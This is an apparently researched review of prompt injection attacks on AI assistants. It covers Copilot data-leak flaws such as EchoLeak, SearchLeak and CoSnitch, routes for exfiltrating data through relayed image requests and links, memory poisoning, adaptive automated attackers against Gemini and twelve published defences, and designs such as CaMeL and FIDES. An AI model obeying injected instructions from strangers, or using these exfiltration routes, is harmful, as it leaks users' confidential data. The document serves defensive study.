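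The remaining layers, including data permissions, limit what a successful injection can do. Copilot has the same access as the employee, and administrators can use sensitivity labels to keep it away from particular files. EchoLeak did not break these permissions, since Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read. They could still have reduced the damage, because an injection cannot make Copilot leak a file it cannot read.

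Microsoft also uses deterministic rules to block known exfiltration routes. It introduced one after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that attackers could extract data through images, and it took similar steps against certain untrusted links. EchoLeak bypassed two of these defenses, the link filter and the list of approved sites.

The last layer is the user's consent. For example, only the user can send an email that Copilot has drafted. EchoLeak bypassed this safeguard because the data left when the browser loaded an image, which browsers do without the user's approval. Requiring approval for every image would hardly help, because users would soon approve them all out of habit.

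### The fix closed the way out

The repairs appear to have been deterministic. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the kind of link used in EchoLeak from outside content, and that Microsoft "reportedly" introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts. Neither change makes the model better at recognising malicious instructions.

This fits Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability, which includes an injection only if it has a security impact, such as data reaching an attacker. By that standard, a Copilot that follows a stranger's instructions is not vulnerable as long as those instructions cannot cause harm. The standard is reasonable when nobody knows how to build a model that resists every injection, but it requires Microsoft to know every way data can leak.

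Reddy and Gujral would prefer to intervene earlier, by never letting Copilot use email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They argue that this design would block EchoLeak, but accept that Copilot would miss some relevant information. For a sales team, which needs to compare customers' emails with internal price lists, that would remove much of the product's value. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments to test the proposal. Microsoft's researchers have developed a more precise version of the idea in FIDES, a system that tracks where information came from and restricts what an agent may do with it.

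### LLMail-Inject, a public contest on an email assistant

EchoLeak was one attack by one team, whereas Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest let anyone attack a simulated email assistant. The contest opened in December 2024, a month before Aim's report. Contestants wrote emails meant to make the assistant call a tool its user had not asked for, in this case to send a message to the attacker. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, escape detection and produce the correct tool call.

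The organisers varied the underlying model, the defence and how the assistant found emails. The defences were Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, a second language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task. Some levels combined all four. Contestants could see whether an attempt had worked and revise it, so these were adaptive attacks, unlike those in the original tests of Spotlighting.

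More than 800 people took part, and Microsoft released a dataset of over 370,000 prompts. Many were repeats, and *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) counts 208,095 unique submissions. The dataset is more useful than any overall success rate, because contestants fail many times before they succeed. The success rate therefore depends on how persistently people tried, and it can be very low even for a defence that somebody eventually beat. A better measure is how many attempts a skilled contestant needs to get past each defence for the first time.

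The contest also left out the last stage of EchoLeak, getting the data out. The simulated assistant could send email by itself, so an attacker only had to control the model. In Copilot, the attacker still had to get the data past the link filter and the browser's rules. A team could have learned a lot about classifiers from LLMail-Inject without discovering that an approved Teams service would relay requests to outside servers.

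### New leaks in 2026

Four later disclosures can be compared with EchoLeak. Two involve the same entry point or a very similar one, and the other two involve attacks that began with a link.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Product | Source of the attacker's text | What the victim did | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Used Copilot | Image request relayed by Teams |
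| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Link | Clicked the link | Image request relayed by Bing |
| ChatMate | August 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document | Asked about the document | Two-way channel to the attacker |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Copilot Personal | Link | Clicked the link | Copilot's own function for reading web pages |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Used Copilot | Image request, saved file link or code |

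*SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot's search page for businesses. The page accepted a search query as part of its web address, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. An attacker could therefore put a prompt in a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and it would run with the permissions of any employee who clicked the link. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the mailbox and leaked the subject line of an email, which sometimes contains a login code.

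Two conventional web flaws completed the attack. First, Microsoft's software made images in Copilot's answer harmless only after the answer was finished, but the browser displayed the answer as the model produced it and had already requested the image. Second, the list of approved sites included Bing, whose image search would fetch any address a visitor supplied. Varonis points out that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack.

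Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). CVSS lowers the score when an attack requires the victim to do something. In this case the victim had to click a link to a real Microsoft address, which phishing filters were unlikely to flag.

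The password leak reported in August affected a different product. Varonis, which found the flaw, says it was in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The United Nations University also reports that the business product was unaffected, and gives a CVSS score of 8.8. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) and Techzine both place the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot instead. Companies still had reason to care about a flaw in the consumer version, because employees can connect a personal assistant to accounts that contain work email.

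Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot Personal could normally only fill in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. An undocumented setting removed that step. The researchers learned of it by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically.

Once the prompt ran, Copilot could search a connected Gmail account. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Copilot could then send data out by putting the data into a web address and fetching that address, just as it fetches a page that a user asks it to summarize. The researchers also showed that hidden instructions on a web page could make Copilot save an attacker's text in its long-term memory. That text would influence later conversations until the user deleted it, and changing the account's password would not remove it.

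Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. The EchoLeak fix had taken roughly half as long. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited CoSnitch.

### Old ways out, some new ways in

In EchoLeak, the attacker's words arrived in an email, which the application could have marked as coming from outside. In the link attacks, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the application put the attacker's words where the user's own request belongs, so even a model that perfectly distinguished users from strangers would have followed them. Spotlighting does not help there, because it marks only text that the application can identify as coming from outside.

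This part of the problem has an ordinary software fix, which is to run a prompt from a link only after the user confirms it, but applying that fix everywhere is harder. Varonis had already used a link to steal data from Copilot Personal in an attack called Reprompt. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that attack as fixed in January. The researchers were surprised to find that the same technique worked in the business search page.

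The methods of getting data out are much less new. SearchLeak used Bing to carry data past a list of approved sites, as EchoLeak had used Teams. Microsoft had said in July 2025 that it looks for variants of each reported flaw, but it missed this one. Engineers can look for such relays without a language model by checking whether any approved site will fetch an address that a visitor supplies. Varonis recommends this check to companies that run Copilot.

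*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by researchers at Cato Networks. Each begins with an unread email, as EchoLeak did. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of them sent data out through Bing. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). All three fixes came after the SearchLeak disclosure, which suggests that the earlier repair left a path through Bing open. AIAIAI.FYI also notes the failure of a documented block on outgoing connections from Copilot's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code.

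*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since the same team exposed EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in saying this. The number of flaws found is also weak evidence, since it rises when more researchers look. The return of the same weakness after repairs is stronger evidence. Cato knows of no real attacks using ReLeak, so the evidence concerns what attackers could have done.

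Of these attacks, ChatMate comes closest to a new pattern. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that opened a live channel into the victim's chat with Copilot, so the attacker could send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and says ChatMate is its first documented case. In the other attacks, the attacker had to write the instructions in advance, without knowing what the victim's files contained.

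The attack still fits Willison's lethal trifecta, but here the attacker can adapt during a single session, so a test that counts how often one fixed document succeeds will understate the danger. A live channel may also be easier to detect, because repeated exchanges with an outside server give a monitoring system more to flag than one image request does.

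## Tests that adapt to the defence: Google's Gemini and twelve published defences

Contestants in LLMail-Inject could see whether an email had worked and then rewrite it. Google DeepMind has automated this process and runs it against successive versions of its Gemini models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the attacks, eight defences and the benefits of training Gemini on the attacks. They tested the models without the extra safeguards in Google's products, so a real attack on Gmail would face more obstacles.

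### How Google attacks Gemini

In a typical scenario, a user mentions a passport number in a conversation and later asks Gemini to summarise a calendar invitation that an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a tool that passes the passport number to the attacker, for example by writing it into the description of the shared event. The attack fails if Gemini only writes out the text of such a call in its reply.

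The attacker doesn't know the passport number or what else the user has discussed, so the same injection has to work in many different conversations. Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario. They used the attack software to develop injections on some of them, then tested the best injection on others. Their attack success rate is the share of these test conversations in which it worked.

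Google's researchers used three main kinds of automated attacker. The first pairs a language model that writes injections with another that criticises them. The second is a tree search that develops promising injections and drops weak ones. The third adds random fragments of text to a plain request and keeps those that make the forbidden tool call more likely. The tree search needs only the target's output, while the others also use the probabilities the target assigns to possible outputs, which outsiders can't always see. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, the best attack succeeded in over 70% of conversations in every scenario. Finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

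Shi and colleagues then tested each defence twice in the calendar scenario. For the static test, they reused injections developed against the undefended model. For the adaptive test, they ran the attackers again with the defence in place.

| Defence | How it works | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Describes injections to the model, with examples | 68% | 98% |
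| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the outside text | 77% | 95% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the outside text, not to reveal private information | 6% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75% |
| Self-reflection | The model checks whether an injection has succeeded | 44% | 66% |
| Outside-text classifier | Another model compares the outside text with Gemini's response | 68% | 15% |
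| User-request classifier | Another model compares only the user's request with Gemini's response | 0.4% | 3% |

Some of the larger changes do not appear in the best results. Against Spotlighting, for example, the attacker with a critic succeeded in 18% of conversations in the static test and 82% in the adaptive one.

The perplexity filter and the outside-text classifier did better in the adaptive test than in the non-adaptive one, even though an adaptive attacker should do at least as well. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences made it hard to identify helpful changes during the search, without making the model any safer. A real attacker can use whichever injection works best, so the higher attack success rate is the better estimate. For the outside-text classifier, that rate is 68%; the adaptive test alone would have given 15%.

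The warning and the user-request classifier held up best. The classifier never reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can influence it only through Gemini's response. But Shi and colleagues think the warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple scenario too closely, because each attack needs just one extra tool call. The warning could also stop Gemini from sharing private information when the user wants it to. And if the user's request is vague, such as asking Gemini to deal with the inbox, the user-request classifier has little to compare the response with.

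### What Gemini gained from adversarial training

Shi and colleagues also used their attacks to train Gemini 2.5. They paired each of thousands of successful injections with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then trained the model on these pairs and added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour.

Google tested Gemini 2.5 on a set of 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which initially looked excellent. Google then ran the attackers against Gemini 2.5 itself, so that the injections were developed against the model being tested.

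| Attacker | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Writer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random fragments | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the six comparisons, which is a real but very uneven gain. Gemini 2.5 almost always ignored injections with random fragments, but fluent ones still worked well. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and the tree search was nearly as successful as before in the calendar scenario.

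The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was more capable in other ways. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so the greater capability may have offset part of the training's benefit. They saw no noticeable loss in general performance, and the model's score on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models.

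Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the tree search's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had reduced the rate to 10.8%, so most of the protection in that scenario came from the warning, a sentence or two in the prompt.

Training against an attacker that keeps changing may work better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) presents a model trained to check each action against the user's task while a simulated attacker, rewarded for variety, produces new injections. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded in about 3% of cases on one model and 4% on another. The results are promising, but each attack was tried on only 40 cases, so one more success would raise its rate by 2.5 points.

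### Google Workspace's continuing cycle

A finished product needs more than one round of training. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps updating the defences of the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other office programs.

New attacks come from Google's human red team, its automated red-teaming, outside researchers and public reports. Google pays outside researchers for the flaws they find and invites some of them to live events where they attack features before release. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, record its technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it.

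Google then uses software to generate variations of the attack. Engineers train classifiers on some of the variations and keep the rest for validation. They also use the variations to revise the instructions of defences based on language models, and to train Gemini itself. Retraining takes time, so for urgent threats they change the settings of deterministic defences, such as rules on web addresses and which tools an agent may use in sequence. Finally, they simulate attacks on the complete applications with and without the new defence.

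The last step fills a gap in the 2025 report, which tested only the model. But Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the cycle works. A classifier validated on variations of the attacks it was trained on may also recognise that whole family and still miss a new kind of attack, much as Gemini 2.5 resisted old injections but was vulnerable to new ones. The human testers and outside researchers matter because they can supply attacks that the software would not derive from the catalogue.

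### Four kinds of attacker against twelve defences

Google was testing its own model. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences published or sold by others as well as by their own companies. Their paper appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Nasr and colleagues sort the defences into four classes:

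- Prompting defences, such as Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, add instructions or markers to the prompt.
- Training defences, such as Meta SecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters, such as Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, use a separate model to detect attacks.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent again with a hidden request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection.

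They also used four kinds of attacker. The first was gradient-based, like many attacks in academic research. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a language model improves through practice, and had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The third was a search attacker, which asked a language model to revise the most promising earlier attempts up to 800 times per scenario. The fourth was human. More than 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

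All four methods follow the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them and revising the best. Nasr and colleagues chose the attacker they thought most likely to beat each defence and did not limit its computing power to what a typical criminal could afford.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the team chat program Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a legitimate task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether an email was sent or money moved, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks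 in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains.

AgentDojo's creators acknowledged that its built-in attacks were relatively simple and expected others to add better ones, but many developers tested their defences only on the built-in attacks. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most success rates reported for early benchmarks like AgentDojo still come from a fixed set of attacks.

The next table shows the results when Nasr and colleagues replaced AgentDojo's standard attack with their search attacker in 80 scenarios. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, which tests Meta SecAlign, because that defence is itself a model.

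| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

The static rates in the table are from Nasr and colleagues' own tests. Most developers had reported rates near zero, such as 2% for Meta SecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, and even PIGuard failed in 71% of scenarios.

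OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini shows another way a static test can mislead. The standard attack had a 0% success rate on this model with or without a defence, so the test could not measure whether a defence helped. The search attacker beat the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Human contestants together beat all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attacker tried, while the search attacker beat 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 beat 75% of them. Most submissions failed. When GPT-5 Mini used Spotlighting, less than 1% succeeded, but that was enough for somebody to win the challenge.

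Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that a tester can at most report that a serious attempt to break it failed. They still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Cheaper attackers and longer campaigns

In later tests, some researchers gave the attacker less information and fewer attempts, to see whether the result depended on ample resources. Others let the attack run for much longer.

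In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a cheap attacker on top of AgentDojo and a related benchmark. Its only feedback is how often an injection succeeded, and it gets six rounds of revision for each target. It has no information about which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask, so each injection has to work for many requests. Even so, it raised the success rate against PIGuard on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 0% of test cases with the static attack to 28%. Against another filter, DataFilter, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

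The success of attacks depended heavily on the user's request. Ma and colleagues divided requests by how much they leave to outside content. The user may specify everything, such as a new address to put on an account, or may ask the agent to pay a bill using the amount and recipient given in a file. The user may also tell the agent to do everything on a to-do list, which leaves even the choice of action to the file. With PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 17% of the fully specified cases and 54% of the to-do-list cases. An attacker's text can look like one more item on a to-do list rather than an instruction to the model, so a filter has no good basis for blocking it.

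This is awkward for makers of agents, because people use agents partly to avoid specifying every step. A test suite of precise requests will make a filter look better than it is. Defences that restrict the agent's actions did not show the same weakness, though some greatly reduced the agent's utility.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied persistent attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, into the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies. These were direct attacks by a user, so the results may not carry over to injections in emails.

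They compared nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all except the output filter. The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. After 25 rounds, no defence used alone had failed completely, but all except the output filter had begun to leak. With more time, the attacker extracted the secrets from all five of those. Input filtering failed in round 39, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt failed in round 277. The attacker typically made little progress for a long time and then suddenly got nearly everything, so a short test could easily have ended just before the failure.

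The configurations with the output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code has to enforce security boundaries. The conclusion is sensible, but this result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The filter looks for exact text from the system prompt, and the scoring software also looks for exact copies of the secrets and longer passages. If the model had revealed a secret in an altered form, both would have missed it.

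The configuration with every defence except the output filter also did better than the headline suggests. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.3. It gave away fragments of its instructions but no secrets that the scorer detected. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells a testing tool that the paper recommends. The safest lesson is that developers should keep passwords and access tokens out of prompts.

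*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, isolates the effect of repeated attempts by keeping the same 21 scenarios, attackers and defending models and varying how many rounds count. When only the attacker's first attempt counts, the success rate is 0% to 1%. In later rounds the attacker can use what it learned from earlier replies, while the defending model has no memory of them. An email assistant that treats each message separately is in the same position, because it would process an attacker's tenth email with no memory of rejecting the first nine.

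By late 2026 the strongest models resisted most older attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a large public contest succeed against recent Gemini models. The researchers therefore built a stronger attacker, in which 16 agents work in teams and share notes, and gave it up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

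Attacking agents powered by Gemini 4 Argon beat Gemini 4 Argon itself in 34% of scenarios, the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90%, and three leading models with publicly available weights in 99%. With 150 attempts instead of 320, their success rate against Gemini 4 Argon was 13%. Agents powered by weaker models almost never beat it within 150 attempts.

A product can therefore become less secure without changing, because attackers get access to better models. The 34% needs careful interpretation, however, because Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's goal a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. They did this to measure whether the model follows instructions from someone other than the user, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model that would log the blood pressure might still refuse to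 send out a password.

### Are these attackers stronger than real ones?

The attackers in these tests had several advantages over real ones. Nasr and colleagues' search attacker could see how confident each filter was that a text was malicious, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. Someone who emails a stranger sees neither, and may never learn whether the stranger's assistant read the message. Hundreds of failed attempts on a real account might also alert the security team.

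The easiest way round most of these limits is for an attacker to open their own account with the same product, test messages on it and use only the best one on the victim. Shi and colleagues' scenarios are similar, since the injection has to succeed in conversations the attacker has never seen. The number of attempts needed is not much of an obstacle either. Against the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attacker's median number of attempts before its first success ranged from 14 to 46, counting only the scenarios it eventually beat.

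Keeping a defence's design secret gives only limited protection. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, the search attacker beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without details of its design, and in 95% with them.

But the objection does apply to the size of the numbers. PIGuard failed in 71% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro when the attacker had up to 800 attempts and detailed feedback. Against AutoDojo's much more limited attacker, it failed in 28% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of extra resources exactly because the models and test cases also differ. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a version of their attacker with a weaker attacking model and 25 attempts on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's external defences switched on. It succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

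Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence can be beaten and did not study how hard it is. Their rates are therefore poor forecasts of how many customers will lose data, but they are the right figures for deciding whether a company can rely on one defence alone to protect its confidential files from a malicious email. An attacker has a reason to make a few hundred attempts to get those files, and the same injection may then work on many other customers. A limited attacker like AutoDojo's is more informative for estimating everyday losses. In either case, the tester should report the number of attempts, the feedback the attacker received and the model it used.

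### Weighing blocked attacks against blocked users

The defences that block the most attacks often block a lot of legitimate work too. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the adaptive attacker's success rate from 100% to 71% of scenarios. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a drop of almost half. Few companies would accept that, and a filter loose enough to be usable would probably stop fewer attacks.

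*Gandalf the Red* (2025) proposes judging such trade-offs by evaluating a defence's effects on both attackers and legitimate users. Gandalf is a public game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. The software records whether they succeed, which gives a large collection of adaptive attacks.

Whether a filter is worth using depends heavily on how many legitimate requests it handles for each attack. Suppose an email assistant receives 100,000 requests, ten of which involve an attack. A filter that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests will stop nine attacks and block about 1,000 legitimate requests. It is worth using only if a successful attack does more than about 111 times as much harm as a blocked request. If attackers adapt and the filter stops only 29% of attacks, as PIGuard did, it will stop about three, and the attack must do more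 than about 345 times as much harm. The theft of a confidential contract could easily be that harmful, but a slightly misleading summary might not be.

Utility scores can also miss some of the damage. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SecFid*, point out that a model can avoid obeying an injected instruction either by treating it as ordinary data or by leaving that text out. Both count as a blocked attack. But if a customer's email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, and the assistant silently drops it from the summary, the user may never know that anything is missing.

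*Gandalf the Red* finds that developers can improve the balance by restricting what the application is for, combining several defences, or using defences that adapt to the attacker. An assistant that only handles invoices, for instance, can reject unrelated actions without inconveniencing many people. Adaptive defences are harder to transfer from Gandalf to email. In the game, the attacker is the person typing, so the software can become stricter with that player. In an indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in the victim's session, so locking that session would lock out the victim. An email assistant would have to apply stricter checks to the sender instead, which the sender could evade by changing addresses.

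## Designs that limit what an injection can do: CaMeL and FIDES

A filter classifies text as malicious or safe, and attackers can keep rewording an attack until the filter misses it. Instead of trying to recognise attacks, some researchers assume that any outside text may be malicious and limit what it can influence. For example, an email might affect the wording of a summary but not who receives the summary.

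The best-known designs of this kind are CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, and Microsoft's FIDES. Both put ordinary software between the model and its tools that tracks where each piece of information came from. An injection may still fool the model, but the software decides whether to allow the resulting action.

### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send Bob the document he asked for in his email". In an ordinary agent, a single model reads both the request and the email and chooses every tool call. CaMeL splits the work between two models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using similar requests. For Bob's document, the steps would be roughly these:

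1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: get Bob's latest email, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
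3. The program passes the email to a second model, the quarantined model, which extracts the name and the address. This model has no tools. If the email tells it to forward the whole mailbox, it can't, although it may return a false name or address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The name and the address both came from an email, so it marks both as untrusted.
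5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy always allows reading an email. It allows sending one only to an address that the user already trusts, and otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

The labels close a gap in the dual LLM pattern. Without them, an attacker could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the document there. The attacker could also make the model return the name of a different document, so that Bob receives a list of salaries. A policy can prevent that too, by checking whether Bob is allowed to read the file.

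The planning model finishes the program before anything opens the email, so the email cannot add a step. The program can contain loops and conditions, but the user's request has to provide enough information to write them. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for a request like "do whatever Bob's email asks".

### The same request through FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which keeps the usual loop where a model chooses one tool call, sees the result and chooses the next. Suppose the task is to send Bob a document named in his email. When the planning model requests the email, the software hides the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planning model can ask an isolated second model to extract the document's name into another variable. The planning model can then use that variable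 to fetch the file, and send the file to Bob's address in the user's contacts.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and read its text. The software then marks the whole conversation as untrusted, which rules out many later actions.

FIDES labels information for integrity and confidentiality. The integrity label marks information as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted information is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the information, and anything derived from two sources is open only to people who may read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco has emailed him to ask about them. An agent that has read both emails drafts a reply to Marco. The permitted readers of the draft are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} =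 {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex.

A policy can then require that the decision to take a serious action came from a trusted context, that every recipient may read the data, or both. Costa and colleagues also describe a controlled exception. If a user wants the agent to create a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the planning model has to learn something from the email. The isolated model can be limited to answering yes or no. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions.

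### Simpler forms of the same idea

Many applications don't need a custom interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection in outside text can still do |
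|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, since the text never reaches the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
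| Dual LLM | A planning model acts without seeing outside text, and a model without tools reads it | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the answer, since this pattern targets injections in the user's prompt |

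Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they would restrict each agent to a particular job. A customer service chatbot that only sends people links to the right settings page can use the action selector, which is by far the easiest design to build. For an email and calendar assistant, they consider planning first, the dual LLM pattern and writing a program.

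Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still, because it only counts an agent's risky properties, without tracking individual values. Its third property covers outside communication, as Willison's trifecta does, but also any change the agent can make, so the rule also applies to an assistant that can delete messages but not send them.

Meta shows three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or have a person check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it can browse the web and then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is another simple deterministic limit. These limits are easy to check, but they apply equally to harmless and malicious messages, whereas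 CaMeL and FIDES can allow one email and stop another.

### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

Both systems guarantee that the software will block any tool call that breaks the policy, or ask the user about it, even if an injection has completely fooled the model. This guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are correct and the user's request is genuine. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that both systems also trust the tools and their descriptions, so neither addresses malicious instructions planted in a tool's description.

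SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the link attacks on Copilot, also violate these assumptions, and CaMeL's planning model would write a program for the attacker. Separating the two models would not help, but a policy on who may receive the data could still stop the theft.

Neither system guarantees that what the user reads is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. An attacker could also get false payment details into a summary, and the user might then pay the wrong account. A developer could require every message the agent sends to contain only trusted content, but the agent could then no longer pass on a summary of a stranger's email.

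The secrecy guarantee also covers only direct flows of secrets into public data. Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent makes. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to be identical in everything the public can see. But the definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent chose. If a user tells an agent to email the landlord only when the account can cover the rent, the email reveals something about the balance without mentioning it. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read a secret.

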